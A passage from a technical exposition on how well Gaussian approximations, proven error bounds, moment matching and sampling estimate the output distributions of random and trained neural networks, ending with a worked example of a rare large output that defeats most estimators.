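average of W₂²/γ ≤ 40 × [α/γ + (β₁/γ)^(1/2) + (β₂/γ)^(4/5)].

- γ is the average squared activation, which is also the output's variance over weights and inputs together.
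- α is the average absolute deviation of ‖X‖² from its mean, divided by n.
- β₁ and β₂ are the mean absolute value and the root-mean-square value of the inner product between the activations at two independent inputs, divided by n.

If α is small, the output has nearly the same variance over weight draws at every input. If β₁ and β₂ are small, the outputs at two different inputs are nearly independent. When all three are small, one draw of the weights, evaluated at many inputs, behaves like many independent draws from the same Gaussian.

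The constant makes the bound too large at practical widths. If the activations were independent standard Gaussians, an especially easy case, the right side would be 10.2 at width 1,024. Pairing each output with an unrelated Gaussian draw gives an average of 2, and the bound falls below 2 only at widths above about 235,000. The true average for these activations is about 1/(2n), or 0.0005 at width 1,024.

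ReLU activations cause a further problem because they are never negative. With one hidden layer, β₁/γ and β₂/γ both approach 1/π, or 0.32, and the bound stays near 39 however wide the network is. The Gaussian in the theorem has mean zero, but each draw of the output weights gives the network a different average output over the inputs. Under He initialisation, differences in this average between draws account for 32% of γ with one hidden layer and about 68% with four. A user can apply the theorem after subtracting each neuron's average from its activation, but it then describes only how the output varies around its mean, so the user still has to estimate the mean by sampling or calculate it.

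The theorem also bounds only the average error over weight draws, so we can't use it to tell which draws have large errors. The bound weakens quickly as outputs are added. When the activations are only weakly dependent, its main term for k outputs is of order k n^(−2/(k+4)). For ten outputs at width 16,384, this is 2.5 before multiplying by the constant.

### Guarantees from gradients and curvature

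Second-order Poincaré inequalities, which Sourav Chatterjee introduced in 2009, give an error bound for one specific network. The ordinary Poincaré inequality bounds the variance of a smooth function of standard Gaussian inputs by the average squared length of its gradient, so a function with small slopes has small variance.

The second-order version starts from Stein's method. Let W be the network's output over random inputs, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For one hidden layer with random weights, the Gaussian error was the average of f′(F)(1 − A), where A was the random conditional variance. Here it is the average of f′(W)(1 − T), where T is a function of the input with mean 1. T is a weighted average of inner products between the output's gradient at one input and its gradients at correlated inputs. If the gradient were the same everywhere, T would be constant and the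 output would be exactly Gaussian.

Applying the ordinary Poincaré inequality to T bounds its variance. The gradient of T involves the second derivatives of the output, and the result is

total variation distance ≤ 3GH/V.

Here V is the variance of the original output over the inputs. G is the fourth root of the average fourth power of the gradient's length, and H is computed the same way from the largest curvature in any direction. The bound compares the output with a Gaussian that has the output's own mean and variance, so a user still needs those two numbers.

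For a network with one hidden layer, worst-case limits on G and H follow directly from the weights. One example has n standard Gaussian inputs, n tanh neurons and Gaussian weights of variance 1/n. The hidden weight matrix stretches a vector by a factor of at most about 2, the slope of tanh is at most 1, and its second derivative is at most 0.77. At width 1,024, the largest output weight is typically about 0.11. Together these give G ≤ 2 and H ≤ 0.33, while V is about 0.39. The bound is 5.0 at width 1,024 and 1.5 at width 16,384, both vacuous, and falls below 1 only at a width of about 40,000.

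The worst-case limits are much larger than the averages they replace. In this example G is about 0.68, and using that value would lower the two bounds to 1.7 and 0.5. In deeper networks the worst-case limits multiply from layer to layer, so using the averages matters even more. But these averages are taken over random inputs for fixed weights, and the user was trying to avoid sampling that kind of quantity. Sampling them takes a backward pass for each gradient and several more passes for each curvature, whereas estimating an output probability directly takes one forward pass per sample. A rigorous interval for G or H would also need a limit on how large the gradients and curvatures can get.

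The inequality doesn't apply directly to ReLU networks, because the ReLU has no second derivative at zero.

### A proven error at every layer

*Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2024) computes an approximation and a proven bound on its error for a given distribution over weights. The weights of different layers must be independent, but weights within a layer may be correlated and have different means and variances. Unlike the bounds of Apollonio and colleagues, this method covers some trained networks, such as those trained by variational inference, which produces a mean and a variance for every weight instead of a single value.

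At a fixed input, the method works through the network as follows:

- The first layer's weighted sums are exactly Gaussian, because the weights are.
- The algorithm replaces this Gaussian with a finite set of points, each carrying the probability of the region nearest to it.
- It applies the activation function to each point.
- Given any one point, the next layer's weighted sums are again Gaussian, so the points together produce a mixture of Gaussians.
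- If the mixture has too many components, the algorithm merges similar ones, then repeats the process for the next layer.

The error from replacing a Gaussian with points on a suitable grid has an exact formula, and the error from merging components can also be computed. The algorithm adds both to the error inherited from earlier layers, then multiplies the total by the largest slope of the activation function and by a limit on how much the next layer's weights can stretch a vector. This gives a proven bound on the quadratic Wasserstein distance. The user can make this bound as small as they like by adding points, which isn't possible with a central limit theorem's bound at a given width.

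The results in the table are averages over 100 test inputs, with ten points for each mixture component and at most five components after merging. The distances are relative to the root-mean-square size of the output. Adams and colleagues estimated the measured distances from 1,000 samples of each distribution.

| Data and random layers | Measured distance | Proven bound |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, one layer of 128 | 0.0006 | 0.053 |
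| MNIST digits, two layers of 128 | 0.0013 | 0.45 |
| Noisy sine curve, two layers of 128 | 0.011 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 images, fixed convolutional layers and two layers of 128 | 0.049 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 images, convolutional layers with dropout and one layer of 32 | 0.27 | 180 |

Dropout switches neurons off at random. A bound of 1 is as large as the output, so the last three bounds give almost no information. Even when the relative distance is small, the error in the spread of the output can be large, because the root-mean-square size includes the mean. The paper prints identical bounds for 10 and 100 points per component, so at least one label is probably wrong. A separate plot shows the bound falling roughly in inverse proportion to the number of points.

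Adams and colleagues report that their method takes tenths of a second per input on a laptop, and that Monte Carlo with 10,000 samples is about 100 times slower. By Chebyshev's inequality, a 95% sampling margin for the mean output matches the proven bound of 0.053 after about 7,200 samples and the bound of 0.45 after about 100. For the network with one layer of 128 units and 784-pixel MNIST inputs, drawing all the weights 7,200 times takes more than 700 million random numbers. Computing the proven bound is much faster than drawing them.

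As with untrained networks, a sampling shortcut removes most of the proven bound's advantage. At a fixed input, the 128 numbers entering the hidden neurons are jointly Gaussian, and so are the ten outputs given the hidden activations. Drawing these directly takes about a million random numbers for all 7,200 samples, which a laptop can generate in a fraction of a second. The proven bound still holds with certainty and covers the whole output distribution.

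The framework also allows random inputs and fixed weights, so in principle it covers the fixed-network average, but it can require too many points to be practical. Replacing a standard Gaussian with two points, one on each side of zero, leaves a squared error equal to 36% of its variance. With 256 independent inputs, halving the squared error requires splitting about 201 of them this way, which takes 2²⁰¹ points. Adams and colleagues avoid such numbers in their experiments because most of the variance in their trained networks is concentrated in a few neurons, which is not the case for independent inputs of equal variance.

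### Exact moments without an error bound

*Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) estimates the output distribution of a network with fixed weights and Gaussian inputs. It derives exact formulas for the means and covariances after one layer with ReLU, GELU, sine, step or probit activations (the probit is a smooth S-shaped function). The formulas also cover residual layers, which add a linear function of their input to their output. After each layer, the algorithm replaces the true distribution with a Gaussian that has the calculated mean and covariance, then continues to the next layer.

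This is close to cumulant propagation with K = 2, which keeps only the first term of each covariance. Wu and colleagues note that in wide random networks the omitted terms are of lower order in the width, so using exact covariances would barely change the error. The omitted terms can matter more in narrow or trained networks, where neurons may be strongly correlated.

With one hidden layer, the output's mean and variance are exact. For deeper networks, Kuang and Lin prove that the error is of order s⁴ when the standard deviation of the inputs is proportional to a small number s. The usual method, which replaces the network with a linear function, has an error of order s². The error here is the largest difference between a test function's average under the true output distribution and its average under the approximation, over all test functions whose first four derivatives are at most 1 in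 size. The theorem requires an activation function with four bounded derivatives, which excludes the ReLU and the step function. It also leaves a constant unspecified, so it gives no numerical bound for a given network and input variance.

The evidence at ordinary variances is empirical. Kuang and Lin tested 36 networks at three input variances each, giving 108 cases. Each network had three inputs and one output, with either 5 hidden layers of 400 neurons or 20 of 100. About half had random weights, and the rest were trained to fit ten random data points. For each case, they took the true mean and variance from 20 quasi-Monte Carlo runs of 65,536 points each.

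Error here is the relative entropy between the Gaussian with the true mean and variance and the Gaussian with the estimated mean and variance. At the largest input variance, the median error of the linear method was 340 times that of exact moment matching. For two versions of the unscented transform, which runs a few chosen inputs through the network, the ratios were about 33 and 2,000. These figures compare approximations with each other, so they don't show whether moment matching beats sampling.

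The reported running times allow a rough test. For GELU networks with residual layers, moment matching took 88 milliseconds on the wide architecture, while 65,536 quasi-Monte Carlo runs took 1.79 seconds. At that speed, about 3,200 runs take 88 milliseconds. Estimating a mean and variance from 3,200 random samples gives a relative entropy of about 0.0003 on average if the output is nearly Gaussian, so moment matching has to be more accurate than that to beat sampling for the same length of time. On the deep architecture, moment matching took as long as about 1,800 runs. The sampling margin for an average depends on the variance or range of the output, not on the number of inputs. Kuang and Lin, however, suggest that moment matching has a greater advantage with many inputs because, they say, the computation Monte Carlo needs grows exponentially with dimension.

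They also construct a network for which their own method fails. A step neuron outputs 2 when a standard Gaussian input is positive and 0 otherwise. A second step neuron turns on only if that output exceeds 3, which never happens, so the network always outputs 0. Moment matching replaces the first neuron's output with a Gaussian of mean 1 and variance 1, which exceeds 3 with probability 2.3%. With an output weight of 1,000, the method estimates an average output of 23 when the true average is 0. The error grows without limit as the output weight increases, so any valid error bound for this method has to depend on the weights.

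### Gaussian limits after training

Training makes the weights depend on the data and on each other, so the usual proofs for random networks no longer apply. One special case is still tractable, where the network is wide enough and training uses small steps. Each weight then moves very little, and the output changes almost linearly with the weights. The matrix that governs this change is called the neural tangent kernel.

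Training on a single input with target y shows how the output can stay Gaussian. Gradient descent on half the squared error, with very small steps, changes the output f at a rate of −k(f − y), where k is the squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights. In the infinite-width limit, k is the same for every random initialisation and stays constant during training. After time t the output is therefore

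f_t = y + e^(−kt)(f₀ − y).

This is a linear function of the initial output f₀, so if f₀ is Gaussian, f_t is Gaussian too. If f₀ has mean zero, the mean of f_t moves from 0 towards y, and its standard deviation shrinks to e^(−kt) times its initial value. At finite width, k differs between initialisations and changes during training, so f_t is only approximately Gaussian.

*Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (2025) studies how fast trained networks with one hidden layer converge to Gaussian processes. Such results concern the population of networks that repeated initialisation and training would produce, not one trained network. The assumption that weights barely move during training is also restrictive, because networks often learn useful features by changing their hidden weights substantially.

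Explicit, tight constants would save far more computation here than they do before training, because each Monte Carlo sample from this population requires a complete training run. If training takes 1,000 steps on batches of 36 inputs, and each input takes about as much computation as three forward passes, one sample is equivalent to roughly 108,000 forward passes. A Hoeffding margin of 0.0136 takes 10,000 such samples. The shortcuts for random weights don't help, because the weights are no longer independent Gaussians after training.

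### Training on a calculated loss

Wu and colleagues tested whether cumulant propagation stays accurate enough during training to replace sampling. They trained a "student" network to imitate a random "teacher", a process called distillation. Both networks had 16 inputs, 16 outputs and four hidden ReLU layers, which were 16 neurons wide in the teacher and 8 in the student. The loss was the average squared difference between their outputs over standard Gaussian inputs.

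To estimate this loss without samples, they treated the two networks as one larger network that receives the same input twice. Cumulant propagation with K = 2 gives the means and covariances of all the outputs. For a teacher output A and a student output B, the loss is then

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The estimate is a differentiable function of the student's weights, so gradient descent can minimise it directly. For comparison, Wu and colleagues ran ordinary stochastic gradient descent with 36 random inputs per step, which takes about the same number of operations. Both methods ran for 256 steps, with separately tuned learning rates.

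Training on the calculated loss worked, but it was slightly less efficient than sampling. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because their estimator has good guarantees only for random weights, and training moves the student's weights away from random ones. Another possible reason they give is that the error of cumulant propagation is a fixed function of the weights, so it can push many steps in the same direction, whereas the sampling error is different at every step and partly averages out over the 256 steps.

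The experiment is small, and its widths of 8 and 16 are far below those at which the method works best. For partly trained networks, Wu and colleagues propose splitting the weights into a structured part, selected by training, and a random part, but they leave the details to future work.

### A rare output of 1,000

A network with a rare, very large output shows how estimates and guarantees can fail. Suppose the output over random inputs is nearly a standard Gaussian, except that it increases by 1,000 whenever the input exceeds 4 standard deviations in one direction. This happens with probability 0.0000317, or about one in 32,000, and raises the average output by 0.032 and the variance from 1 to about 33.

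Two neurons with step activations are enough to produce this behaviour. One, in the first hidden layer, turns on when the input passes the threshold. The other, in the second layer, turns on when its input from the first exceeds 0.5, and it connects to the output with a weight of 1,000.

Moment matching gets the first neuron's average exactly right, because the inputs are Gaussian. But it then uses a Gaussian with mean 0.00003 and standard deviation 0.0056 to approximate a value that is almost always 0 and occasionally 1. Since 0.5 is 89 standard deviations above that mean, the second neuron's estimated average is effectively zero, and the method misses the entire shift of 0.032. Cumulant propagation also misses it at any practical order, because every coefficient in its expansion of the second neuron is negligible at that distance.

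A Gaussian with the output's exact mean and variance would still describe the output poorly. A Gaussian with variance 33 is more than 3 units from zero about 60% of the time, while the actual output is that far from zero about 0.3% of the time.

Sampling can fail too, because a sample of 1,000 inputs contains no rare output 97% of the time, and the results then look like draws from a standard Gaussian. The textbook 95% interval has a margin of about 0.06, and over repeated sampling it contains the true average only about 83% of the time. With 10,000 inputs, coverage falls to about 35%, because the rare output is still absent 73% of the time but the margin is only 0.02.

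An interval that uses the known range of the output remains valid. If the rest of the output always lies between −5 and 5, the full range is −5 to 1,005. With 1,000 samples and no rare output among them, the 95% margins are:

| Interval | Margin |
|---|---|
| Textbook normal (not valid here) | 0.06 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 10 |
| Hoeffding | 43 |

Shrinking the Hoeffding margin to 0.03, about the size of the shift, takes 2 billion samples. The empirical Bernstein interval takes about 870,000.

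A user who finds the two neurons in the weights can do much better. If the second neuron never turns on in 1,000 samples, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on how often it turns on is 0.37% at the 95% level, so the rare output adds at most 3.7 to the average. A user who recognises what the first neuron computes doesn't need to sample, because the contribution is exactly 1,000 times the Gaussian probability of exceeding 4.

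Methods with proven bounds are affected differently. Suppose steep ramps replace the steps, so that the output rises by 1,000 as the input direction moves from 4 to 4.1. The slope there is 10,000, so the method of Adams and colleagues would multiply earlier errors by at least that much, giving a valid but useless bound. The second-order Poincaré bound would also be vacuous if the user knew G and H exactly. But only about one input in 90,000 falls on the ramp, so if the user estimated G and H from 1,000 inputs, the sample would almost certainly miss it and the resulting "bound" could be small but wrong.

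Wu and colleagues argue for training on calculated estimates because stochastic gradient descent may never sample a rare event with a very high loss. Sampling in the distillation experiment used 9,216 inputs in total, and an event as rare as this one would appear among that many only about a quarter of the time. But a calculated loss helps only if it accounts for the event, and cumulant propagation would miss it with these two neurons.
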